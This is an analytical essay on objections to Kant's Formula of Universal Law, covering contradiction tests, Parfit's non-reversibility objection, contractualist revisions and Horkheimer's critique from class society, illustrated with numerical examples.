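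This reading has the advantage of using "contradiction" in the ordinary sense, while Korsgaard needs a specifically practical one. It also matches Kant's statements that a failing maxim contradicts itself and that in every violation of duty we would find a contradiction in our own will. Kleingeld finds similar language in notes, probably from 1764–65, in which Kant describes the thief as willing from a private perspective what he rejects from a public one.

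Kleingeld also gives a different account of how the law leads lenders to refuse. On the logical reading as Korsgaard presents it, repeated violations cause the practice of promising to die out, which sounds like a prediction about society. Kleingeld thinks we only have to spell out what the law necessarily and immediately implies. If both the borrower and the lender know that the borrower won't pay, he has not promised anything, so her argument doesn't depend on trust declining over time. It therefore needs fewer background facts, but it relies heavily on the assumption that everyone knows about the law. Without that assumption, false promises would go on working until lenders realised what was happening.

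Jens Timmermann objected that the contradiction must lie in the imagined world, because the agent has to think of himself as part of it. On his account, the borrower transfers himself and his maxim into that world and finds that the maxim doesn't work there. Kleingeld replied in 2021 that if nobody can conceive of the borrower's maxim as a law, there is no world for him to transfer himself into. Timmermann also suggested that her account of the contradiction really describes a wrongdoer's divided will. She rejects this too, because a wrongdoer wills one principle for himself and a different one for everybody else, which is consistent. He would run into the contradiction only if he asked whether he could will the same principle for both.

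Mark Timmons, following Samuel Kahn, argues that the contradiction between the two acts of will is superfluous, because if a maxim cannot be a universal law, we already know that acting on it is wrong. Walschots (2023), in *The Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, makes the related criticism that the agent's first mistake is to will an incoherent law at all. He adds that if the law makes no sense, it is hard to say what the agent has willed, or why it should be the exact opposite of his maxim.

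Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, answers with an analogy. A learner who can't start the engine fails the driving test itself, not a separate test of starting engines, even though he never drives. Similarly, a maxim that cannot be a law fails Kant's single requirement, which is that one be able to will it as one's own and as a law at the same time. This is a good answer to Timmons, but it does not answer Walschots's question about what a person wills when he tries to will an incoherent law. Kleingeld's premise is that whoever wills something also wills what he knows it immediately implies, and it is unclear how to apply this to a law that nobody can coherently will.

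Kleingeld claims to handle violence better than Korsgaard does. She agrees that a world of universal killing is conceivable, but argues that nobody can will it. Every finite rational being wills the means to its present and future ends. A person who willed a law of killing out of hatred would also will that others kill him whenever they hated him, which would destroy the will that has those ends. Her argument also applies to the maxim of killing one person without consent whenever this would save several others, which passes the test on Korsgaard's practical reading. If all transplant surgeons secretly killed suitable passers-by for their organs, they would still achieve their purpose of saving more lives.

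However, on Kleingeld's argument, murder fails at the same stage as it did for Dietrichson, alongside the refusal to help others. She denies that this makes the duty not to kill an imperfect one, citing a 2019 paper in which she argues the point. But she also says that the two stages match Kant's division between perfect and imperfect duties, so if killing is an exception, something else has to explain why the duty not to kill is strict. Her argument also needs a premise about what all finite rational beings will. In 2017 she had counted the absence of such a premise as an advantage, whereas Walschots argued that she would have to assume at least that everyone wills their own happiness.

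### Parfit's dilemma

In the second of his Tanner lectures, Parfit asks how many people would have to fail for a maxim to be ruled out. One answer, which he finds in O'Neill, is that a maxim is wrong unless everyone could act on it successfully. This test rules out killing for gain, because some attempts at murder would fail. It also rules out "rescue people who are in danger" and "understand Kant's philosophy", because not everyone would succeed at those either.

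O'Neill could reply that it matters why people fail. A successful rescuer does not stop others from rescuing people, whereas someone who coerces others takes away their ability to do the same, at least for a time. Parfit answers that a person who buys the last ticket to a concert also stops others from doing the same. The test could be narrowed so that a maxim fails only if some people's success would prevent others from *ever* succeeding. Murder would fail this test, because the dead cannot commit murders. But "become a doctor" would also fail, since not everybody can be one and those who succeed keep some others out.

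Alternatively, a maxim fails only if nobody could succeed when everyone accepted it. Parfit thinks Kant uses this criterion, since Kant says that *no one* would believe the false promise. But hardly any other maxim fails this test. If everyone killed, injured and coerced others whenever they would benefit, some would still get what they wanted. Most liars intend to lie only when it benefits them, and in most situations it doesn't. So even in a world of self-interested liars, most statements would be true and some lies would be believed. Some thefts would also succeed, because people could not always protect what they owned.

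Parfit concludes that Kant's criterion is either much too strong or much too weak. He also tries a compromise, under which a maxim fails if far fewer people could act on it successfully if everyone accepted it. That compromise would make it wrong to give surprise parties or to buy only second-hand books.

Kantians can deal with the case of the aspiring doctor fairly easily. Korsgaard says that a person who becomes a doctor to make a living wants certain features of the profession, and that the maxim should mention these features instead of the profession itself. One can also will that everyone try to become a doctor. Kleingeld notes that a player who tries to win a game can will that all the other players try to win too, and that many games would be impossible if they didn't. An applicant to medical school can likewise will that all the other applicants try to get in.

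Killing and stealing for gain are the difficult cases, and here the Kantian has to rely on Korsgaard's argument about security. She imagines theft as the standard way of acquiring things, while Parfit imagines people who steal only when they would gain by it, which is closer to most thieves' maxims. How insecure everyone would be in Parfit's world depends on how often theft is profitable and how well people can guard their belongings. A rich man with high walls and armed guards might keep what he stole, while a neighbour living in a tent would soon lose it. If everyone acted on this maxim, it would then defeat the neighbour's purpose but not the rich man's. Korsgaard wants to avoid a test whose results vary with people's desires, but here the results seem to depend on people's resources.

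Parfit also describes right acts that fail the test. During the Second World War, a German civilian knows that the authorities are rounding up and killing Jews. His maxim is to lie to the police whenever this could help Jews escape. The police believe him because most Germans think it wrong to lie to the police. If everyone thought such lies permissible, the police would not believe anybody, and nobody could help Jews in this way. So the civilian's maxim fails for the same reason as the borrower's. Their lies differ only in purpose, which the criterion does not take into account.

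A Kantian might borrow Korsgaard's answer to an older objection. The British philosopher F. H. Bradley argued in 1876 that a duty to help the poor contradicts itself, because if everyone gave to the poor there would be no poor people left to give to. Korsgaard replies that the purpose of giving is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty fulfils that purpose better. Parfit accepts this reply. The same reply might help the civilian. His purpose is that Jews escape, and police officers who can't trust anyone's word have lost a main source of information. But if the police had enough men to search every house, universal lying would defeat his purpose and his maxim would fail.

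Parfit gives another case that the reply does not fit. A man fights duels to preserve his honour but always shoots to miss. If all duellists did this, duelling would become a farce and die out, and he could no longer use it to preserve his honour, so his maxim fails. The maxim of always shooting to kill passes, although it is clearly worse. Parfit says it is no objection to the first maxim that it would put an end to duelling.

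Korsgaard admits that Kant's theory is least plausible when other people have already introduced evil into a situation. Her account of unfairness suggests why the civilian is such a hard case for her. He takes advantage of other people's truthfulness, as the borrower does, but we don't blame him, given what the police are using that truthfulness to do.

### Hegel and the unreturned deposit

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had already asked what entitles Kant to take a practice for granted. He was criticising an example in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, in which a man whose maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means holds a deposit that nobody can prove he received. Kant asks whether it could be a law that everyone may deny such a deposit, and answers that the law would destroy itself because nobody would make deposits.

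Hegel replied in an essay of 1803, *On the Scientific Treatment of Natural Law*. According to a paraphrase by H. B. Acton that Korsgaard quotes, he argued that a system without deposits contradicts a system with deposits, but does not contradict itself. Kant seems to find a contradiction only because he assumes that everyone wants there to be deposits, and so property. Hegel was more interested in why there should be property, which Kant does not address. Hegel generalised the point in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), where he wrote, as Kleingeld quotes, that a contradiction must be with "a content that is already presupposed as a fixed principle". Theft conflicts with the principle that people should respect property, but a world without property is coherent. If so, the formula is empty, since it condemns only what we already believe to be wrong.

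Korsgaard answers that the contradiction lies in a man who uses the deposit system while willing a law that would abolish it, not in a society without deposits, where Hegel looks for it. Kant need not assume that everyone wants deposits, because the man himself wants them as a way to get rich. Kleingeld similarly replies that the maxim conflicts with the same maxim as a law, and that no further value is involved. The teleological reading cannot reply this way, because it has to presuppose that people need promises or deposits, and Hegel can ask why they do.

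These replies show that the test is not empty, since it condemns the man with the deposit without first assuming that property is good. But they don't answer Hegel's question about property, because they establish only that a person who relies on a practice, whatever it is, may not profit by breaking its rules. Korsgaard does suggest that some rules about the use of things are unavoidable, because it is hard to imagine an economy that doesn't guarantee particular people the use of particular things at particular times, much as an employee "owns" the furniture in his office. This is a reason to have some rules of possession, but it doesn't favour any particular distribution of land or wealth.

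The gap matters most when the practice is unequal. Three families might own all the land in a valley and rent it to everyone else. A tenant who promises next season's rent, knowing he will never pay it, gets his field because other tenants are honest. His maxim fails just as the borrower's does. A landlord who charges as much as his tenants can bear, and evicts those who fall behind, breaks no rules. If every landlord did the same, there would still be leases and he would still collect his rent, so his maxim involves no contradiction in conception. The verdict on the tenant may be fair, since his lie makes life harder for other tenants who need credit, but it would be the same even if the three families' grandfathers had stolen the land.

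A Kantian can say that the grandfathers' maxim of seizing land by force fails the test, if Korsgaard's argument about security is sound. But this does not apply to the present owners, who only inherited the land. McCarty's example of slavery seems more promising because it appears to show that some institutions are too unequal to be universal, but a slave owner can include his position in the circumstances of his maxim, as the rich man did who refused to give to the poor. "As a free citizen, I will own slaves" applies only to free citizens, and all of them could own slaves without contradiction. Suppose that one of his slaves escapes by pretending to go on an errand. Her plan works because masters trust their slaves with errands, and if every slave did the same, masters would keep them locked up. So her maxim fails the test while her owner's passes, unless his maxim contains something he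 cannot rationally will.

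## Contradiction in the will: what the needy and the secure can each will

All free citizens could own slaves without contradiction, so Kant's test condemns the slave owner only if he cannot rationally will that they all do so. Kant illustrates this part of the test with a prosperous man who refuses to help anyone. The man could one day need help himself, and by willing that everyone act as he does, "he would rob himself of all hope of the assistance he wishes for himself" (4:423, in the translation Parfit uses).

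Kant leaves some steps unstated. One way to fill them in is:

1. Every finite agent has ends that it may be unable to reach alone.
2. A rational agent who wills an end also wills the indispensable means that lie in its power.
3. So a rational agent wills that help be available in case it cannot reach its ends alone.
4. Anyone who wills that nobody ever help anyone wills that no such help be available.
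5. So no finite agent can rationally will a law of never helping.

In the test, I imagine that my maxim becomes a law through my will, so whether help is available depends on me. This supports the move to step 3, which may otherwise look doubtful because other people's help is not usually in my power.

Step 1 is harder to defend. Kant's word "wishes" suggests that the argument relies on what the man happens to want, in which case a man who never wanted help would escape it. Step 1 must therefore rely on ends that no human being can lack. *Is the Categorical Imperative Self-Refuting* accordingly asks whether universalising the maxim would frustrate any intention that a person must have simply as a human agent. The blog post *Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* (2012) likewise argues that wanting help is not optional in human life, even if some people are convinced they will never need it. The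 argument would not apply to an agent without this need, such as a self-sufficient machine.

### The odds of needing help

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected to Kant's argument by imagining a man so self-reliant that he would endure any hardship rather than accept aid. His more damaging objection was that even if everyone in distress does want help, a strong man may weigh the chances of life and decide that he and people like him would gain more than they lost if nobody helped anybody.

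Suppose, for illustration, that a law of mutual aid requires each person to give up 10 units a year in time and money. A person who falls into need and gets no help loses 100 units, and help would prevent the whole loss. Under a law of non-help, a person's expected yearly loss is then 100 units multiplied by the chance that he will need help that year.

| Yearly chance of need | Average yearly loss if nobody helps | Yearly cost if everyone helps | Preferred law |
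|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 10 | Help |
| 2% | 2 | 10 | Non-help |

Neither person has made a mistake, because the law of help makes anyone whose chance of need is above 10% better off and anyone below 10% worse off. If "can will" means "would be better off under", the maxim of never helping fails for one of them and passes for the other, although Kant expects everyone to reach the same verdict.

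A cheaper law would not remove the difference. The secure person would accept a law of help that cost him up to 2 a year, while the needy person would accept one that cost her up to 20. So on this reading a person's duty to help shrinks as his own position improves, even though he can then usually afford to help more. Max Horkheimer made a related point about rich men and charity. Temperament would matter too. A cautious man with a 2% risk might pay 10 a year for peace of mind, as people do when they buy insurance, while a gambler with a 20% risk might prefer to bear the risk.

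### Herman on dependence

Barbara Herman answered this kind of objection in her 1984 essay "Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons". She thinks Kant's question is which law a dependent being can will, whereas the calculation shows which law a person would bet on. Her argument relies on two facts. First, nobody can rationally give up certain ends, because they are conditions of being a rational agent. She calls what these ends require "true needs". Second, no human being can guarantee that he will always meet his true needs alone. So anyone who wills a world without help wills away something he may need for an end he cannot rationally give up. It makes no difference whether his chance of needing help is 20% or 2%, since he cannot reduce it to zero.

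This also answers Sidgwick's self-reliant man. He can avoid much dependence on others by limiting his ends to what he can achieve alone, for example by giving up mountaineering or a large house. But he can't give up the ends he must have to pursue any others.

One might object that people rationally take small risks with their lives for trivial gains. A man will drive to the coast for an ice cream, knowing that he could die on the way, so the secure man should be able to accept a 2% risk of need to save 10 a year. A defender of Herman can reply that the driver accepts the risk of a crash without willing that no ambulance come if he crashes, whereas the secure man wills in advance that nobody help him, whatever happens. This reply seems good if he wills a law under which nobody ever helps, but it is weaker against a law that provides only a little help. The driver could rationally vote against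 stationing a rescue helicopter beside every road, though it would save some lives and might save his. The odds and the costs therefore become relevant again when people have to decide how much help to provide.

So Herman's argument establishes a limited duty to help. Nobody may adopt a policy of never helping, however rich or strong he is. But the duty concerns only true needs, so a man who won't lend his neighbour a boat for a holiday does not violate it. He also need not sacrifice his own true needs to meet someone else's. Within these limits, the argument does not determine whether he should give 10 a year or only 1, which fits Kant's view that helping is an imperfect duty.

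The argument also leaves open whom he must help. Suppose that the people with a 2% risk all belong to a hereditary caste, and that a member's maxim is to help his own caste and refuse everyone else. If every member acted on this maxim, he could still expect help if he needed it, while people outside the caste would get nothing from its members. Helping only his own caste would probably cost him less than 10 a year, because its members seldom need help.

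### Maxims that nobody can turn against the agent

Parfit thinks cases like this reveal a general fault in the Formula of Universal Law. When I apply Kant's formula, I imagine everyone doing to others what I am doing to them, and I may know that even then nobody would do it to me, whereas under the Golden Rule I imagine other people doing it to me. Parfit called this the impartiality objection in his 2002 lectures and renamed it the Non-Reversibility Objection in the first volume of *On What Matters* (2011).

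Often this difference doesn't matter. Parfit says Kant's formula works best under three conditions: many people could act in the same way, each act has similar effects however many people do it, and the burdens fall at random or roughly equally. Much self-interested lying and violence meets these conditions. Each person gains from his own acts but loses more from everyone else's, so he cannot rationally will that everyone act as he does.

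Kant's formula works even better than the Golden Rule for acts such as overfishing and pollution, where each act imposes only a trivial burden on any one person. A fisherman might not mind another boat taking a few extra fish, and so might see nothing wrong in taking a few himself. But he cannot will that every boat do it, since there would soon be no fish left.

Parfit's main counterexample is a white hotel owner during segregation who turns away Black travellers. Every hotel owner around him does the same, so his maxim is already universal among the people to whom it applies. The borrower would lose the trust his lie depends on if his maxim became a law, whereas the hotel owner would keep the world he already lives in and likes. Kant does not seem to have considered such a case, because he assumes that a wrongdoer's maxim is not yet a law.

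Parfit does not let us argue that the owner cannot rationally will this law because it is unjust, or because a rational person would care about the travellers. If we have to assume that excluding people is wrong in order to show that it fails the test, we learn nothing new from the test. The appeal to concern for others conflicts with what Parfit takes to be the main idea of Kant's formula, that a wrong act may well be rational for the person who does it, but that he could not rationally will everyone to act that way. A defender of the formula therefore has the difficult task of showing that privileged people are irrational, by non-moral standards, to want to keep their privileges.

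Interpreting rational willing as Herman does would not help. Parfit notes that some Kantians speak of true needs or rational agency rather than self-interest, and says he could restate most of his arguments in those terms. A law that excludes only Black travellers does not threaten the hotel owner's own true needs.

Another version of Kant's formula considers a world in which everyone believes the act is permissible. This version is, if anything, worse, because a slave owner could happily will that everyone, including his slaves, believe slavery is justified.

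Rewording the maxims symmetrically does not help here, just as it did not help with the rich man who gives nothing to the poor. Men could will that each sex treat the other as inferior, because they might lose little by it where they have more power. Similarly, the strong could will that the strong and the weak each try to exploit the other, because the weak would not succeed.

Korsgaard defended the formula as a response to everyday selfishness, which includes taking advantage of other people. Parfit answers that taking advantage of the poor and weak is everyday selfishness for the rich and powerful.

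### Does Kant's test already exclude such maxims?

*Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* replies that the hotel owner has not really submitted to Kant's test. The general principle behind such cases is to exploit the ways others are more vulnerable than oneself, in order to have mastery over them. Anyone who willed this as a universal law might become its victim. On this view, the maxim fails once it is stated properly, without anyone having to imagine being in a Black traveller's position.

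The reply works well when people can lose the advantage they exploit. A strong man may fall ill, and a rich man may go bankrupt. A Roman who enslaved prisoners of war could himself be captured. If Herman is right, such a person cannot excuse himself by saying that the chance is small. But a planter who enslaved people only because of their race had no such reason to worry, since his own ancestry could not change.

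The planter is still vulnerable in other ways. He might fall into debt or belong to a religious minority, and then somebody could exploit him under the general principle of exploiting whoever is vulnerable. But it is hard to show that he acts on that principle. On O'Neill's account, that depends on what he would do in other circumstances. If the hotel owner would give a free room to any white traveller who was ill or penniless, he evidently has no policy of exploiting the vulnerable in general, so race belongs in his maxim. A bully who mistreats everyone weaker than himself would then fail the test, while a racist who is kind to other white people would pass.

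We could insist on the general wording because race is not a good reason to turn anyone away, but that is a moral judgement of the kind Timmons draws from the Formula of Humanity. Parfit accepts that much in Kant's wider theory condemns racism, and his objection is only to what the Formula of Universal Law implies. The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of Kant's ethics as a whole, but not of this formula on its own.

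### Changing who must be able to will the law

Several philosophers have proposed readings of Kant on which the hotel owner clearly fails the test. Parfit regards all these readings as revisions of Kant's formula. He counts nearly twenty statements of the formula in Kant, none of which mentions what everyone could will. He also finds no suggestion that people should imagine being someone else or not knowing who they are.

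Thomas Nagel's version, the closest to the Golden Rule, requires an agent to ask whether he could will the law if he were going to be in everyone else's position. The hotel owner could not, because he would be among the travellers he turns away. Parfit objects that Kant, in explaining why the man who refuses to help others cannot will his law, mentions only the help this man would himself lose. John Rawls raised a more general problem about a similar proposal by Hare. If I imagine living all of these lives, I may think one person's suffering is outweighed by another's pleasure, as though both were mine, when in reality nothing compensates the person who suffers.

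In his lectures on the history of moral philosophy, Rawls suggested instead that Kant assumed two limits on what people know when they apply the test. They ignore people's particular features, including their own, and the specific content of people's aims. They also reason as if they did not know which place they would have in the imagined world. The hotel owner therefore can't rely on being white, and the secure man can't rely on his 2%.

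Hiding this information makes people impartial, but it does not guarantee that they will choose a law of help. Suppose that half the population has a 20% risk of need and half has a 2% risk. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone would expect to lose 11 a year without help, so he would choose the law of help and pay 10. If three-quarters of the population were secure, he would expect to lose only 6.5 a year, less than help would cost, so he would choose non-help. The needy quarter would still be better off with help.

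Rawls's own theory of justice also uses a veil of ignorance, but he denies that people behind it should assume an equal chance of being anyone. He argues that, since they know nothing about the probabilities, they should make the worst position as good as possible. In the example, the worst-off person loses 100 under the law of non-help, while nobody loses more than 10 under the law of help. People behind the veil would therefore choose the law of help, however few people were at risk.

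Parfit objects to this argument that an assumption of equal chances would make people just as impartial, so Rawls has no good ground for excluding it. He also objects that giving absolute priority to the worst-off person can be absurd. Suppose Green could live to 25 while a thousand other people lived to 80, or to 26 while the others lived only to 30. By Rawls's argument, the second outcome would be better because it gives Green one more year. Rawls restricted the argument to the basic structure of society and agreed that it gives unacceptable results for other questions of distribution.

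Letting people bargain without the veil, knowing who they are, would suit the secure. Suppose one person has a 20% risk and another a 2% risk, and their mutual aid costs 20 a year in total. The secure person loses only 2 a year if they fail to agree, so he will contribute no more than 2, and the needy person has to contribute at least 18. She will accept, because she would lose 20 a year without an agreement.

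Parfit makes the same point without figures, arguing that people with more resources have bargaining power because they have less need to reach agreement. Some philosophers, such as David Gauthier, accept a morality based on mutual advantage. Rawls rejected it, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

T. M. Scanlon lets people know who they are, but he reads Kant as asking whether *everyone* could rationally will that a maxim be a universal law. Scanlon argues that if Kant had meant only the agent, Kant would have been wrong to think that his various formulas have the same implications. In Scanlon's own theory, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject, so the question is what people can justify to one another. An essay on Parfit's book in *The New York Review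 of Books* describes this concern with what equals owe one another as common ground between contractualists and Kantians.

To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, Scanlon compares the burdens that different principles would impose on individuals. The law of non-help leaves the needy person 10 a year worse off than the law of help, while the law of help leaves the secure person 8 a year worse off than non-help. The needy person's complaint is therefore stronger, even if there are three secure people for every needy one, because Scanlon does not let the secure add their complaints together. The difference is far greater if we compare what people lose when need actually strikes, which is 100 against 10. The Black traveller can also reasonably reject a principle that lets hotels exclude him, since frustrating the owner's wish to exclude him is hardly a comparable burden.

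Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, argues that Scanlon is wrong to ignore numbers. Suppose doctors could give one person twenty more years of life, or a thousand people five more years each. Parfit thinks the thousand people could reasonably reject a principle that favoured the one, because together they would lose 5,000 years. This is plausible when the difference is so large. But if we add up burdens the same way in the mutual-aid case, the secure majority would win, because under a law of help three secure people lose 24 a year and the needy person gains 10.

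### Parfit's Kantian Contractualist Formula

Parfit proposes the Kantian Contractualist Formula: "Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will." It replaces Kant's test of what each agent could will alone with a test of what all of us could will together. Parfit suggests that Kant never made this change because he assumed it would make no difference, but the case of the needy and the secure shows that it does.

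If rational people could will only what was best for themselves, no principle would pass, because the needy person could not will the law of non-help and the secure person could not will the law of help. Parfit therefore needs a different account of reasons, in which people have reasons to care about others as well as themselves and can often rationally act on either when these conflict. He imagines that you and a stranger are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and that rescuers can save either her life or your leg. You could rationally choose either, but she could not rationally choose to die to save your leg. Saving her life is therefore the only choice that both of you could rationally accept.

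The same reasoning applies to the hotel owner who excludes Black travellers. He could rationally will that he keep his privileges, so Kant's original formula would still permit his act even if we allowed that he has reasons to care about others. But the travellers could not rationally will their own exclusion, so a principle that permits it fails the requirement that everyone be able to will it. On Parfit's account of reasons, the owner and other privileged people could also rationally will a principle of equal treatment.

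The formula is less decisive when the two people's stakes are closer in size. In the example, the needy person gains 10 a year from the law of help and the secure person loses 8. If each could rationally accept either law, the formula gives no basis for choosing between them. Parfit argues that the principles everyone could will are those whose acceptance would make things go best, so Kant's revised formula supports rule consequentialism. If the figures measured well-being and the secure greatly outnumbered the needy, rule consequentialism might favour the law of non-help. Parfit could resist that result, since he thinks benefits to worse-off people deserve some priority. Even so, many Kantians will doubt that a theory that depends on adding up gains and losses is still Kant's.

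Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics*, doubts that Kant was a contractualist. Parfit begins from Kant's remark that the victim of a lying promise "cannot possibly agree to" the way the liar treats him. The German verb is *einstimmen*, which Rosen says means to coincide, as two watches agree, rather than to agree to a proposal. The usual verb for consent is *zustimmen*, which Rosen says never appears in Kant's moral writings. If he is right, the idea that moral principles need everyone's consent comes from Kant's modern readers. This evidence concerns what Kant meant and leaves open whether the revised formula is better.

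Parfit's formula condemns the slave owner, because his slaves could not rationally will that everyone accept principles permitting slavery. It is less useful to a slave who escapes by pretending to go on an errand, because if everyone accepted the principles that everyone could will, nobody would own slaves and she would have no master to deceive.

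## The objection from class society and competing interests

To try to stop privileged people from passing Kant's test, Parfit and Scanlon change who must be able to will the law. Horkheimer (1933), in *Materialism and Morality*, attributed the problem to the economy instead. He agreed with Kant that reason need not serve only private advantage. But he thought that people who compete for a living, however conscientious, cannot tell what would be good for everyone, because their interests conflict and none of them can see how his own work affects society as a whole.

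Horkheimer had first-hand experience of this economy. His father owned textile factories in Stuttgart and took him out of school to work in the business, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*. He later directed the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt, which had begun as a Marxist study group. Dabrowski notes in *On Horkheimer's "Materialism and Morality"* that Horkheimer's essay was his last contribution to the institute's journal before the Nazis' rise forced the institute out of the city. Horkheimer used "materialism" to mean an approach that explains moral ideas by the living conditions of the people who hold them.

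### Private interest and the general interest

His argument has roughly six steps:

1. To apply Kant's test, a person has to compare his private interest with a general interest, in the form of a law that could hold for everyone.
2. To make this comparison, he has to know how conduct like his affects society as a whole.
3. In an economy of competing private owners, nobody knows this.
4. So each person judges the general interest from his own position.
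5. Conscientious people in different positions therefore universalise different rules.
6. So even if everyone obeyed the categorical imperative, the conflict between them, and the misery that comes with it, would go on.

Step 3 relies on a description of capitalism in which everyone looks after his own property, and society survives because people can profit only by producing things that others need. Nobody plans the result. For example, a mill owner who buys faster looms may supply cheap shirts to thousands of families and put forty weavers out of work. Horkheimer says that a person's labour causes both welfare and misery for others, and that he never learns how much of each, or for whom. Being unselfish doesn't solve the problem. If the mill owner keeps his old looms for the weavers' sake, families who can barely afford shirts will pay more for them.

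Horkheimer calls the pursuit of economic advantage the natural law of this society. Kant's imperative requires people to compare it with a different law of nature, one that society as a whole could live by. The comparison would make sense if private gain and public need necessarily coincided. Because they coincide only haphazardly, people experience the general interest as a vague demand of conscience and have no criterion for weighing it against their own. Horkheimer thinks Kant described this inner struggle accurately but mistook it for a permanent feature of human life.

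A Kantian can object to step 2. Kant asks the borrower only to work out what would happen to promises like his in an imagined world, not what his lie will do to society. The borrower can do this without understanding the wider economy. The step is more plausible for contradictions in the will, because a mill owner who asks whether he could will that all mill owners buy faster looms needs some idea of what would happen to the weavers.

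### Kant's four examples in a competitive economy

Horkheimer goes through Kant's four examples to show how little a good will achieves by itself. On suicide, he asks why a man left hopeless by misfortune could not will his maxim as a law. He prefers an essay by David Hume, who denied that such a death harms society. Hume also remarked that people with health, power or authority have better reason to be content with the world, which suggests that philosophers who are sure life is worth living may think so only because they are comfortable. But Korsgaard rejects Kant's argument about suicide without mentioning class, so the example is weak evidence of a fault peculiar to class society.

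Horkheimer discusses the false promise in only a few lines. He says that to judge it, we would have to know what the money is for and what the relationship between the two parties is. But the test does give an answer here, and it is the same for rich and poor, though Horkheimer could complain that it protects the landlord. The valley tenant who promises rent he will never pay fails the test, and so does a merchant who cheats a widow of her savings.

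Horkheimer's treatment of the neglected talent is more original. Kant argues that a comfortable, idle man cannot will that everyone neglect their talents. Horkheimer asks what the man would want if he did decide to develop his own. In a competitive society, he would hardly want all his rivals to do the same, so he would have to wish that his resolution did not become a universal rule.

Suppose someone takes up the violin, hoping to win the one vacant place in an orchestra. Every other violinist who practises reduces his chances, so he would be glad if they were lazy, though he needs doctors and violin makers to be diligent. A Kantian can reply that wishing others were lazy is different from willing it. Kleingeld says that a player trying to win a game can will that the others try to win too. By the same reasoning, the violinist's maxim of practising seems to pass the universalisability test.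 But Horkheimer shows that competition gives people a constant motive to hope that others will neglect their talents. Kant recommends developing talents because they serve all sorts of possible aims, and he does not consider aims that only one person can achieve.

Horkheimer makes two points about the rich man who refuses to help. First, he finds Kant's appeal to possible future need unpersuasive, because once the sum is large enough to be tempting, the rich man does well to prefer a secure present to an uncertain future. This is close to Sidgwick's objection, and Herman's answer about dependence applies to it. His second point is new. If the rich man puts his own interest aside and asks what would be good for society at large, he will declare "with the utmost sincerity" that large contributions do harm, while the beggar will have a quite different theory. Horkheimer adds that on taxes and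 wages there will be as many beliefs about what befits a universal law as there are social groups.

### No answer, biased answers or the wrong addressee

Horkheimer moves quickly between three complaints, each of which needs its own evidence: that the test gives no answer, that its answers depend on the position of whoever applies it, and that it addresses individuals when institutions have to change.

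It is hard for anyone to say whether he could will a general practice if nobody can trace its effects. This complaint resembles Hegel's charge that Kant's formula is empty, but Horkheimer blames a lack of knowledge, which a differently organised society might supply. His own example counts against the complaint, because the rich man and the beggar both reach a verdict. He can conclude only that their verdicts differ and that the test doesn't help them agree.

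The complaint about biased answers is stronger. It also differs from Parfit's Non-Reversibility Objection. The hotel owner in Parfit's example wills a law that suits him at other people's expense, whereas Horkheimer's rich man believes that his law is good for the beggar too. Requiring a law that everyone could rationally will may therefore not settle the dispute between the rich man and the beggar. Suppose that 100 mill workers each earn 100 a week and a proposed law would raise the wage to 110. The mill owner believes that 30 workers would lose their jobs and earn nothing, while the union secretary believes that only 2 would.

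| | Jobs left | Total weekly wages |
|---|---|---|
| No new law | 100 | 10,000 |
| New law, on the owner's estimate | 70 | 7,700 |
| New law, on the secretary's estimate | 98 | 10,780 |

The owner and the secretary may both sincerely want what is best for the workers. If they imagined having an equal chance of being any of the workers, the owner would still reject the law and the secretary would still support it. A veil of ignorance hides a person's place in society but does not correct their beliefs about how society works. Rawls allows people behind his veil to know the general facts of economics, but the owner and the secretary disagree about those facts.

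A defender of Kant can say that the fault lies in a person's economic beliefs, not in the test. Any moral theory that takes circumstances into account needs background facts, and a utilitarian mill owner would probably overestimate the job losses too. This reply is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with Kant's confidence that a person can settle what is right without knowing the ways of the world. Horkheimer himself insists that conduct be judged by whether it is actually compatible with a universal law, not by whether people believe it is, and he wants a correct theory of society to decide this rather than conscience.

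Horkheimer exaggerates when he says that nothing essential would change if everyone observed the imperative. If employers never deceived their workers and nobody made a policy of refusing help, many lives would be better. But good conduct by individuals would leave some problems unsolved. Suppose ten rich households each resolve to support one of ten poor families for a year. If they choose at random without consulting each other, the chance that all ten miss a given family is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, three or four families would get nothing, while others would have two or three sponsors. None of the donors has neglected a duty, since Kant leaves them some choice about whom to help. The town needs an office that keeps a list of families and coordinates the donors.

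### A society in which people could apply the imperative

Horkheimer argues that people who want their maxims to be fit for universal law must create a society in which they can tell whether a maxim is fit, rather than discard the categorical imperative. He thinks people's interests conflict so sharply because they own different amounts and kinds of property, so he wants society to administer productive property in the general interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this as a planned economy that would solve a problem of social coordination. People could then see how their work served others, and duty would seldom conflict with interest, so morality in Kant's sense would lose most of its purpose.

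Horkheimer finds the beginnings of this idea in Kant, who hoped for a constitution under which each person's freedom could coexist with everyone else's. But he thinks Kant imagined that society as made up of the same separate individuals as before, whose private decisions would add up to the welfare of all. Horkheimer thinks such harmony would be a miracle as long as ownership divided them. He expects groups, rather than individuals acting alone, to bring about the change, though conscience plays a part in what groups do.

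A plan might not end the disagreement. If the workers in the example owned the mill together, nobody would have a profit to protect, but they would still have to decide who works the night shift and whether to buy faster looms. The planned economies of the twentieth century did not abolish such disputes, and their governments often punished people for raising them. *On Onora O'Neill's Critique of Rawls, and on Rawls' non-Kantianism* (Marey, 2021) attributes a more principled objection to Kant. Everybody wants happiness, but people find it in different things, so a ruler who makes happiness the principle of law imposes one conception of it on everyone and becomes a despot. Horkheimer could answer that his plan would give equal weight to each individual's happiness, but somebody would still have to compare one person's happiness with another's.

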